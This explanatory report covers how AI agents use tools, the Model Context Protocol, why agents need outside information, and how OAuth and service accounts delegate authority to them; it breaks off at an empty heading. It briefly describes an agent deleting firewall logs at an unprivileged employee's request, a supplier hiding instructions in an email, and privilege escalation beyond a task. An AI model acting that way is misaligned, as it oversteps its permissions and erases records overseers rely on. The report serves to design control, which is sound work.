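# Why AI agents need information from other systems, and why that makes them harder to control than rule-based automation

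## Classifiers, scripted automation and agents

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program trained to read and produce text, operates other software to complete a task. The model chooses an operation, such as searching a mailbox, and ordinary code carries it out. The model then reads the result and chooses the next operation. Developers began building agents in large numbers after OpenAI gave them a way in 2023 to connect its models to outside functions. Development sped up when Anthropic published an open standard for such connections in November 2024.

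Companies had already automated a good deal of office work, and much of it still runs on older kinds of software. A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a model that only assigns a label or score to a fixed kind of input. Rule-based automation, also called scripted automation, is software that follows steps and branches its authors wrote in advance, such as a program that runs a company's monthly payroll.

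Definitions of an agent vary with the definer's purpose. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from five countries distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems because agents accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) focus on information in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They describe systems that take in instructions, acquire further context from other resources based on those instructions, process it, and may then act. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the shortest of the three definitions in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describing AI models "repeatedly calling tools in a loop" on a person's behalf.

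In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop, which chooses tool calls to pursue a goal and reads their results before choosing the next. A tool call is a structured request from the model that surrounding software executes on another system. The context is all the text available to the model when it chooses its next step, including the results of earlier tool calls.

The definition excludes some systems that people call agents. If a programmer has a language model summarise every incoming letter and then translate the summary, the programmer has set the order of the steps, so the system is rule-based automation that uses a language model. The same is true of basic retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents and attaches them to a question before the model answers. Booth and colleagues also exclude this technique from their project.

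### One invoice, handled three ways

In this invented example, a company orders 100 chairs at £43 each and issues a purchase order, its formal record of what it agreed to buy, for £4,300. The supplier delivers the chairs and sends an invoice for £4,800.

The company's fraud classifier takes a few figures about the invoice: the amount, the gap between invoice and order, how many years the supplier has been on file, and whether its bank details changed recently. It returns a number such as 0.07, meaning a low estimated chance of fraud. It cannot find out where the extra £500 came from, and it does not pay or block anything, so a person or another program has to act on the score.

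The payment script does act. It reads the invoice from the accounts inbox and the order from the purchasing system, then compares the supplier, the order number and the total. If all of them match, it instructs the bank to pay. If any differs, it puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk, as it does with this one. The script can move money, so a bug could be expensive. But a programmer chose every system it touches, and anyone who reads the code can list every action it could take.

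The clerk now gives the invoice to an agent and tells it to "sort out the difference", without saying where to look. The £500 might come from a typing error, a price rise, a delivery charge, or extra goods that nobody ordered. The agent reads the order, searches the email, opens the supply contract and checks the delivery record. Then it writes to the supplier and amends the ledger, the company's book of accounts. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and a different invoice would lead to different ones.

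| | Classifier | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A fixed row of figures about the invoice | Set fields from the invoice and the purchase order | An instruction in ordinary language, then whatever the agent retrieves |
| What comes out | A fraud score | A payment, or an entry in the queue | An email to the supplier, a ledger entry, a report to the clerk |
| Other systems touched | None directly; other software gathers the figures | Inbox, purchasing system, bank, queue | Any its tools reach: here purchasing, email, contracts, deliveries, ledger |
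| Who chooses the systems and steps | The designer, at design time | The programmer, at design time | The designer chooses the tools at design time; the model chooses among them, and fills in the details, at run time |

Design time is the period before a system is in use, and run time is while it is working. The bottom row of the table matters most for control.

The classifier and the script also depend on outside data. The classifier's figure for recent changes to bank details comes from a supplier database, so the score will be misleading if that database is out of date. The script stops when the purchasing system is offline. In both cases, though, someone chose the inputs in advance and could check the source, settle the format and arrange access once. The agent's designer can only decide which systems the agent can reach, and the model chooses during the task which of them to consult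 and what to do there.

How much choice this leaves depends on the agent's tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) treats an agent's tools as defining its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. An agent that can only read delivery records and contracts has a small action space, so it could explain the £500 but not pay it.

A little notation makes the difference exact. A classifier computes *y* = *f*(*x*): one input, one output, finished. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the agent's loop as two lines:

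aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

Here q is the task and π is the agent. The history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ) holds everything the agent has observed and done so far. In the first line, the agent draws its next action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the task and the whole history. In the second line, the outside software S, in state sₜ, executes the action, moves to a new state and returns a new observation. That observation joins the history, and the loop repeats until the agent submits its work.

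So every observation from an outside system becomes part of the input to every later choice. The symbol ~ means that the agent draws its action at random from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this complicates ordinary security practice, which often starts by analysing a program's code to see what access it needs. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect composes a new one for each task.

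### What happens in a single tool call

The agent uses a tool to check whether all the chairs arrived. Before the task began, the software around the model placed a description of each available tool in the context. The description of this tool gives its name, a sentence or two on what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of its arguments and their types.

The model then produces a request in place of ordinary prose. Stripped of its technical wrapping, it might look like this:

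```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_delivery_record",
            "arguments": {"order_number": "PO-2217"}}}
```

So far, the model has only produced text in an agreed format, and it has no connection to the warehouse. The surrounding software recognises the format, can check the arguments against the schema, and sends the request to the delivery system. The delivery system looks up the order and returns a message that 100 chairs arrived on 15 July. The software adds this message to the context, and the model runs again to make its next choice, which may be another tool call or a final answer to the clerk.

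The delivery system will normally require a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers, such as reading delivery records but not editing them. A policy is a machine-checkable statement of which actions an agent may take, on what, and under which conditions, such as a rule that a person must confirm any payment above £1,000.

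The whole task is a chain of such calls. One possible run, again invented:

| Step | Tool call | Result added to the context | How it bears on the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch purchase order PO-2217 | 8 July: 100 chairs at £43 | The invoice has 100 chairs at £48, so the gap is in the price |
| 2 | Search the supplier's emails for "price" | 2 June: chairs will cost £48 from 1 July | A price rise explains the £500, if the contract permits it |
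| 3 | Open the supply contract | New prices apply 60 days after written notice | The new price starts on 1 August, after the order |
| 4 | Fetch the delivery record | 100 chairs arrived on 15 July | Nothing is missing, so the company owes £4,300 |
| 5 | Email the supplier to request a £500 credit note | Message sent | The accounts should show the dispute |
| 6 | Amend the ledger: approve £4,300, dispute £500 | Entry saved | The agent can report to the clerk |

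Each result could have changed what the agent did next. If the search in step 2 had found nothing, the sensible next step would have been to ask the supplier about the price. If only 90 chairs had arrived, the company would owe £3,870 and the agent would have to claim a larger amount in the email. A programmer could write a branch for either case, but would first have to think of it. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Steps 1 to 4 all use perception tools. A mistake would affect the company at steps 5 and 6, where the agent acts on what it found in the earlier steps.

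### The Model Context Protocol

Developers have to build the connections to the mailbox, the contract store and the ledger. Before there was a shared protocol, they often wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a system, which comes to M × N connectors for M applications and N systems. With one, each application and each system needs one adapter, for a total of M + N. For 6 applications and 40 systems, the count falls from 240 to 46.

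Most developers now use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. Anthropic created it and, in December 2025, gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. The official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview describes three participants. The host is the AI application in which the model runs. An MCP server is a program that offers the functions of another system, such as the company's ledger, and can run on the same machine or remotely. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server.

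MCP standardises how servers describe tools and how agents discover and invoke them. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and argument schema of each tool it offers. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model requests a tool, the host routes the request to the right server as a `tools/call` message and adds the result to the model's context. Servers can also offer prompt templates and resources such as files and database records.

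The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification separates faults in the structure of a message from errors in executing a tool, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. It recommends that the host show execution errors to the model so that the model can correct its request and try again. A scripted connector needs an error branch to handle these errors, whereas with MCP the model interprets the error message as it does other text.

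The tool list can change while an agent is running. A server may add, alter or withdraw tools, and a host that has subscribed to such changes will typically fetch the new list at once. The list can also depend on the scopes of the credential sent with the request. So even the set of actions available to an agent connected through MCP may depend on run-time conditions, unless its designer fixes the list.

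The specification says tools are meant to be "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them automatically, based on its understanding of the situation and the user's prompts. It recommends that developers always let a person refuse a call, but the protocol does not enforce this. The July 2026 version gives servers a cleaner way to stop and ask for input. A server can answer a call with a notice that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), expects to use this for queries that would delete data.

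That release also removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can handle the next one. A server that needs continuity, such as for a half-finished payment run, returns an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. The maintainers say this works better than hidden session state because the identifier is visible to the model, but it also relies on the model to copy the right one.

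MCP does not give tools a common meaning. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search` that does something quite different, and each server's developers describe its tools in free text. For access rights, the protocol relies on OAuth, an existing standard for issuing tokens. The reduction from M × N to M + N therefore saves work only in connecting systems. The programmer who once wrote a connector between an application and the ledger usually also decided when the application should use it. Under MCP, the model makes that decision based on the tool's description.

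Adoption has been very fast. When Soria Parra (2025) announced the handover in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, there were 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported the protocol. By the July 2026 release, monthly downloads of the main kits were close to half a billion.

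Downloads are a loose measure of use, since a developer setting up a new virtual machine can add to the count without any agent doing any work. Figures for actual calls are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. The foundation gives no absolute number, it has an interest in the protocol's success, and OpenAI was extending MCP support in ChatGPT during the same months. Still, growth that large is hard to attribute to counting methods. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, gives a more grounded figure in the July announcement, where he says that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on the company's service each month.

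Server counts also need to be adjusted downward. Stein began with 73,338 candidates from public repositories and, after filtering and checking, kept 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability (2026)* examined 1,520 servers from Smithery, a public directory, and found that an agent could connect to only 627 of them without extra purchases or special keys.

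In Stein's study, action tools, which let agents change things rather than just look them up, rose from 27% to 65% of total MCP tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so an agent that amends ledgers is still less typical than one that edits code. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and probably reflect what developers try out more than what companies run every day, but the shift towards action tools is clear enough.

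### Tools compared with screens

An agent can also use a computer the way a person does, without purpose-built tools. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, and the model responds with keystrokes or a mouse click at certain coordinates. Software executes the input and returns a new screenshot. This is still a loop of tool calls, but the tools are a general-purpose mouse and keyboard. This may be the only way for an agent to use the company's ledger if it is a twenty-year-old program that can't connect to other software.

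*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems (2026)* describes the choice between tool calls and clicks as a trade-off between structure and reach. A tool call specifies its operation and arguments, while the meaning of a click depends on the window layout, which field is active, timing, and whether a notification has just covered the button.

For some years screen operation was also much less reliable. On WebArena, a test built from realistic websites, the best early agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. Screen operation has since largely caught up with text interfaces. Aggarwal and Welleck gave one model the same operations through a screen and through a text interface. Across four sets of tasks, the scores were within four points of each other, and the screen scored higher on two. However, the tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and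 marking objects in video, which are quite different from accounts work.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to office work. It used 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including spreadsheets and word processing, and gave screen agents and command agents the same goals, starting states and final checks. Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Command agents could make changes only through a library of prepared commands, so they are a fair stand-in for agents with purpose-built tools. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent passed 48.2%.

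The gap arose because the command library could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks, as nobody had written commands for the rest. When the researchers added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They treat this figure as an upper bound because they had used the checks to find out which commands were missing. In a sample of 80 failed runs by the command agent, 93.8% failed because commands were absent or did not behave as documented. The screen agent got the sequence of steps wrong in 61.3% of its sampled failures and could not find the right control in the rest.

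Agents work more slowly through a screen than through commands and scripts. In *OpenComputer (2026)*, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 141 seconds per task using commands and scripts and 622 seconds using the screen, although the screen agents passed more tasks.

The limits of a tool interface also help with control, because the agent can do only what somebody has built a tool for. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can do nearly anything the logged-in person could. Developers seem to like that breadth. In Stein's data, tools that open up unconstrained environments, such as a web browser or a whole computer, make up 14.3% of all tools but 45.4% of downloads. Many of these tools are MCP servers, so an agent's use of MCP alone does not show that its actions are narrowly limited.

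Policies are also harder to write for agents that act through a screen. A rule about a tool called `approve_payment` can refer to the amount and the payee, but a rule about clicks can refer only to coordinates, and the same spot may hold "Save" in one window and "Pay" in the next. Christodorescu and colleagues call rules at that level brittle. They describe one system for web browsers that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the site, since these carry the meaning of the action regardless of what the agent clicked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using structured calls wherever their meaning and access rights are adequate, using the screen where no other method works, and applying the same policy checks to both.

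## Why an agent needs information from other systems

The invoice agent read four records before it wrote to the supplier. An experienced clerk would have done much the same, because an invoice doesn't show when the supplier announced a price rise or how many chairs arrived. The information an agent lacks falls into five kinds, which differ in how quickly they go out of date and whether better training could ever supply them.

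### Five kinds of missing information

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff, so it doesn't learn about later changes. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives the example of PayPal, where Enrique Lores became chief executive on 1 March 2026. A model with a February cutoff will tend to name Alex Chriss as chief executive.

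Private records, such as the company's supply contract and emails, are also missing, because the company never published them. Some private facts are not in the records either. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on tasks where only the person they are helping knows some of the facts that matter. For instance, a purchasing manager may have agreed to the new chair price by phone, and the agent can learn this only by asking.

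An agent also needs to know the current state of the systems it works on, such as whether a colleague has already paid the invoice. The agent can read a signed contract once at the start because it rarely changes, but it has to check the payment status just before paying because that status can change after an earlier check.

The results of an agent's actions do not exist until it acts. After submitting an amendment to the ledger, the agent has to read the reply to find out whether the amendment was accepted. Coding agents depend heavily on this kind of information because they change a program, run its tests and check which ones fail.

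Finally, an agent needs instructions that explain what a tool does, which arguments it takes, and how the company wants its staff to record a dispute. In the experiments in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the agent learns about its tools only from their descriptions and what they return. Developers also write longer instructions called skills, which are folders of procedures, reference material and sometimes scripts that an agent opens when it needs them for a task.

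A larger model may know no more about recent changes than a smaller one. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. They asked models whether statements about these facts were accurate. Each statement had one version with the current value and one with the old value, so guessing would score about 50%. Without search, the models scored between 45.7% and 58.4%, and qwen3-8b, the smallest of the open models, scored highest.

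More frequent training would shorten the gap but not close it. A company could also train a model on its own contracts and emails, but the model's copy would fall behind the originals, and the contract store could no longer control who sees what is in the contracts. Training cannot supply the current state of a ledger or the result of an action the agent has not yet taken.

Better training reduces the need for instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills written by experts helped agents in eight fields. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. The researchers attribute such differences to how well training already covers a field. They also had three agents write their own skills before starting work. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points, partly because some of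 the skills were confidently wrong. But even a very well-trained model cannot work out a company's private conventions from general knowledge.

### Choosing each step from an incomplete view

Researchers call the agent's situation a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means the agent receives observations instead of the full state. *ProgAgent* (2026), which takes the framework from a 1965 paper by Åström, includes databases, files and tools in this hidden state.

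The outside software's response depends on the true state sₜ, but the agent's choice π(· | q, hₜ) depends only on the task q and the history hₜ. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), π is a language model and hₜ is the text of its prompt.

This limits what a better model can do. Suppose the invoice is valid in state s and a duplicate in state s′, and the agent has read nothing that differs between the two. The history hₜ is then identical in both states, so the agent pays with the same probability. If developers train it to pay less readily, it will pay fewer duplicates but delay more valid invoices. To do better in both states, the agent needs an observation that differs between them, such as an entry in the payment records. Training can improve π, including how the agent chooses what to look up, but the missing fact enters hₜ only if the agent looks it up or asks for it.

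In many tasks, the result of one lookup determines what the agent should look up next. One question in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks about another with a severity score 0.7 points higher. The agent has to find the first vulnerability before it knows which score to look for. A script could fetch everything before the model runs only if the lookups were independent and the designer could list all the information the agent would need.

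In the invoice example, if the email had been about broken chairs rather than a price rise, the agent would have checked the returns records instead of the contract. If each result can lead to any of five systems, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible routes through six lookups, before counting the possible search terms. A designer can list the five systems but not every query the agent might send them. Booth and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how to limit an agent's access if its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

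Giving the model every record about the supplier at the start may well be the simplest design for a small supplier with one contract and a dozen emails. However, those records won't include the results of later actions, and the payment status may go out of date while the agent works. With a larger supplier, most of the records will also be irrelevant, which can lower accuracy.

### What a lookup is worth

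A lookup takes time and may cost money, so an agent needs some way to decide when to make one. *ToolGate* (2026) applies the value of information, an idea it takes from Howard (1966): an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The value V of a lookup is the expected loss from the best choice without it, minus the expected loss from the best choice with it:

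V = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Eₒ[ minₐ E[L(a, s) | o] ]

Here L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a when the true state is s, E is an average weighted by probability, and o is the result of the lookup. The lookup lets the agent choose a different action for each result, instead of having to choose the same action for every state it might be in.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the £4,800 invoice duplicates one the company has already paid. Paying a duplicate would lose the company £4,800, and holding a valid invoice would cost it £100 in late fees and staff time. The agent can check the payment records before deciding whether to pay or hold the invoice.

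| What the agent does | Average loss if valid (90%) | Average loss if duplicate (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without checking | £0 | £4,800 | £480 |
| Holds without checking | £100 | £0 | £90 |
| Follows records that are always right | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Follows records that are wrong 5% of the time | £5 | £240 | £28.50 |

If the agent doesn't check the records, it should hold the invoice and accept an expected loss of £90. Perfect records would remove the whole loss, so checking them would be worth £90. If the recorded status is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss is £28.50 and the check is worth £61.50.

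Of that £28.50, £24 comes from duplicates that the records wrongly show as unpaid. Tool results like these, which look normal but are wrong, are called silent errors. If the error rate is above about 15.8%, the check is worth nothing, because the agent would do better to hold every invoice whatever the records show.

The value of a lookup also depends on how uncertain the agent was beforehand. If only one invoice in 1,000 were a duplicate, the best choice without a lookup would be to pay. The expected loss from paying would be £4.80, so even a perfect lookup could not be worth more than that.

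Agents seldom have such precise figures. *From Questions to Decisions* gets round this by framing each task as an optimisation problem, so that software can calculate how much worse a plan could be if a fact stayed hidden. In ordinary work, an agent has to estimate the value of learning a fact. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents weighed the expected gain from asking a user a question against the burden on the user. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

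Estimating the value of a tool call can be harder than estimating whether a model needs help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on language models' internal activity. The classifiers predicted fairly well whether a model needed help, but poorly whether the tool would provide it. A model's need for help depends only on the model and the task, while the value of a call also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

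### The same model with and without access

In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up outside text once before the language model answers. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches, so each result can affect the next query. Current agents work in much the same way.

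Several groups measured the gain in 2026 by running the same models with and without access. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, open questions about their changed facts, such as which club a footballer plays for. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Its researchers kept a question only if three people had each failed to solve it within half an hour. The models could search the web, open pages and run code.

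Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 work tasks, with and without skills, which are instructions written by experts. The agents could always use files and run programs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the instructions. Wu and colleagues asked models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs and scored the facts from 0 to 1. Each model answered once without search, once with compulsory search, and once with the choice of whether to search. A summary of Anthropic's results for its model Claude Mythos Preview covers *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions.

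| Source | Task | Tested | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | Questions on facts that changed after training | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Multi-step questions on obscure recent facts | 11 models | Under 2% each | 28.0% to 43.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Work tasks, with and without written skills | 18 pairings | 33.9% on average | 50.5% on average |
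| *Humanity’s Last Exam* | Very difficult academic questions | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Descriptions of entities, compulsory search | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The gain is largest on questions where researchers chose facts that the training data could not contain, and almost zero where GPT-5.5 could already give a good answer. The six open models that Wu and colleagues tested had more to gain from a search, and their scores rose by 0.11 to 0.20. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are hard for people too, who solved only 31% of questions of the same kind when they searched the web. The gain on academic questions does not come only from outside information, since the tools included code execution.

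When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it searched for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85, the same as without search. If it had searched only for the entities where searching helped, as judged in hindsight, it would have scored 0.94.

These comparisons depend on how the prompt is worded. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that giving models tools makes comparisons with tool-free reasoning more sensitive to prompt wording. Even without search, Walters and colleagues found that requiring answers to end with a fixed line cut GPT-5.6 Luna's acceptance of false statements by 17.5 points. A difference of 0.01 therefore means very little, but wording cannot plausibly explain a difference of 70 points.

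### When outside material lowers accuracy

Extra text can make an answer worse even when nobody intends it to. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added useless text to eleven existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 77.8 on the original tests, 70.8 with a random document added, and 48.0 with text that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. On GPQA, a set of science questions that need no documents to answer, one random document lowered the score from 84.4 to 72.0.

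The researchers also gave models tools such as document search and calculators. The tools raised scores on the clean tests and lowered them on the noisy ones. A misleading passage could affect the agent's plan, which then led to more irrelevant searches.

Newer models have related problems. In one *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, six models tried to answer an older set of questions by searching a document collection. The researchers had removed every document that supported the right answers. With no tools, the models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. With the stripped collection, they solved 6.2%. Some of this drop may be reasonable caution, since finding no support for an answer is a reason to doubt it. But the remaining documents included near misses, and the researchers conclude that these led models away from answers they would otherwise have got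 right.

Models also have trouble with conflicting information. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that every model tested performed worse when the evidence contained contradictions. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers placed two incompatible answers in a text of about 1,000 words, and the models nearly always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still left most contradictions unmentioned after the researchers removed that request. An invoice agent that reads £43 in the order and £48 in an email could likewise pick one figure without mentioning the other, and dispute the wrong amount.

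A model can also fail to use correct evidence that is available to it. When Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna in August whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and incorrectly answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Across all the models in a controlled version of the test, 6.4% of answers based only on search snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

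An agent does better when it reads more of the relevant page, but not when it reads extra pages chosen at random. The model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 out of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the relevant page itself. It stopped accepting them when the researchers put that page into the prompt.

Written instructions can also make an agent perform worse. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same written instructions, called skills, on nine pairings of a model with agent software. On 36.78% of tasks, the skills helped some pairings and hurt others, in some cases because an agent struggled to carry out the recommended procedure.

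Some tasks need no outside access because the request already contains the material, such as a letter to translate, a report to shorten or a contract clause to explain. A strong model can also often answer questions about settled general knowledge without looking anything up. Wu and colleagues found that requiring the model gpt-oss-120b to search lowered its factual score on 32% of the entities it already described well. Search improved 44% of the descriptions where the model's unaided answer was weaker.

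*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a small experiment in which four models estimated figures on subjects such as health and personality. Web search made the estimates worse overall. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setting, seemed to benefit, and its improvement was not statistically significant.

An agent can use some tools without connecting to another system. For example, it can add up the lines of an invoice with a calculator on its own machine, without a credential or a connection to the company's records. It does need that connection to find out whether the company has already paid the invoice.

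## Whose authority an agent uses

The mailbox, the contract store and the ledger each require a credential from the invoice agent. The agent can act under the clerk's authority, in which case the ledger treats its requests as the clerk's, or it can have its own identity. The choice determines which permissions apply and whether an auditor can later find out who approved the £4,300.

### Borrowed authority and a separate identity

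An agent can act with a person's authority by working in a browser where that person has logged in. If a clerk has logged in to a ledger, for example, the ledger receives the same requests from the agent as it would if the clerk were typing. It applies the clerk's permissions, and if the agent approves the wrong amount, it records the clerk as the approver.

Alternatively, an administrator can create a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. The ledger then applies the agent's permissions and records the agent's name. Auditors can tell the agent's entries from the staff's, and the administrator can suspend the agent without locking anyone out. But the log no longer shows who gave the agent the task. Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18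 months* that if the log shows only that a service account opened sensitive data, investigators can't tell who authorised it or why.

Both arrangements become harder to manage when an agent serves several people. Suppose the clerk may amend ledger entries, only the finance manager may change a supplier's bank details, and the agent works for both. If the agent borrows their authority, the software around the model holds each person's credential and has to pick the right one for each task. The ledger rejects any attempt to change bank details with the clerk's credential. If the agent has its own account, that account needs permission for both operations, so the ledger will accept a change to bank details no matter who asked the agent to make it. Some other check has to stop the clerk from changing bank details through the agent.

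The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies issued in May 2026 includes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

Borrowed authority has a different weakness when several users share an agent. The agent may read payroll records for the finance manager and keep some of the figures in its context or in stored notes. If it later uses them to answer the clerk, the payroll system cannot refuse access because it receives no new request. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user has the right to see the combined answer.

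A third arrangement uses a token that identifies both the user and the agent.

| | User's own login | Agent's own account | Token that names both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiving system sees | The user | The agent | The user and the agent acting for them |
| Whose permissions apply | The user's | The agent's | The user's, within the token's scopes |
| What the log can record | The user only | The agent only | Both, if the system logs both |
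| When the agent serves several users | The software must pick the right login | Anyone who can instruct the agent may reach whatever it can reach | The software must pick the right token |

The six agencies recommend that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want organisations to keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Scott adds that an agent shouldn't have access to everything its user does, because it may complete a task in ways nobody expected when the user got those permissions.

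### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth, the standard for issuing tokens that MCP also uses, lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. If the company's ledger is an online service, the clerk would connect the agent to it roughly as follows:

1. **Consent.** The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the ledger's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The clerk signs in there, so the agent never receives the password. A page names the software and lists the scopes it wants, such as reading and amending entries, and the clerk approves them.
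2. **Token.** The authorisation server returns a short-lived code, and the software trades it for an access token. The token carries the approved scopes and an expiry time, commonly about an hour away. The software may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens without asking the clerk again.
3. **Presentation.** The software attaches the access token to every request it sends to the ledger. The model doesn't need to see it. Most of these are bearer tokens, which means that anyone with a copy can use them.
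4. **Check.** The ledger checks that an authorisation server it trusts issued the token, that the token is meant for this service and has not expired, and that its scopes cover the operation. It should also check that the clerk has permission. If everything is in order, it carries out the request.

None of these checks examines the reason for the request. Suppose the agent sends the ledger a request to approve £4,800 instead of £4,300. The agent may have misread the contract or followed a sentence that the supplier hid in an email, or the clerk may have decided to pay the full amount to keep the supplier happy. In all three cases, the ledger receives the same request with the same valid token, so it approves the payment.

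Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a definition that makes the gap precise. For a user's request *q*, they write T_q for the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, including the arguments of each action. Any action outside T_q counts as privilege escalation. If P is the set of actions that the token permits, the ledger tests only whether an action *a* belongs to P:

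a ∈ P, but a ∉ T_q

Any action that meets both conditions passes the check, although the task did not require it. The ledger could not easily test for T_q instead, because it never receives the clerk's request. Ji and colleagues also point out that T_q is often unknown in advance.

A payment script could also misuse a broad token, but a reviewer can check its code against the token's scopes before it runs. An agent's actions are not written out in advance, so the reviewer can check only the scopes.

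### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

The MCP specification makes authorisation optional. A server that runs on the clerk's machine usually takes its credentials from its settings, such as a key in a configuration file, and the consent steps don't apply. For remote servers, the protocol uses OAuth, and Booth and colleagues note that it follows the draft of OAuth 2.1.

When the agent's software first contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server rejects the request and returns the information needed to find its authorisation server. The software sends the clerk there to sign in and consent, and requests a token for that particular MCP server. It then attaches the token to each request.

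The specification requires the MCP server to reject tokens meant for any other server and forbids it from passing the agent's token on to another system. To call the ledger, the server must obtain a separate token. Without these rules, a dishonest or compromised server could use the tokens it received to enter other systems, and the ledger's log could attribute the server's requests to the agent's software.

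So the agent reaches the ledger through two connections, each with its own credential. The token for the first connection may identify the clerk as the user to the MCP server. But if the server's developers gave it a single company-wide account for the ledger, the ledger will record only that account. To trace the payment back to the clerk, an investigator would also need the MCP server's log and a way to match its entries with the ledger's.

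### Recording the user, the agent and its sub-agents

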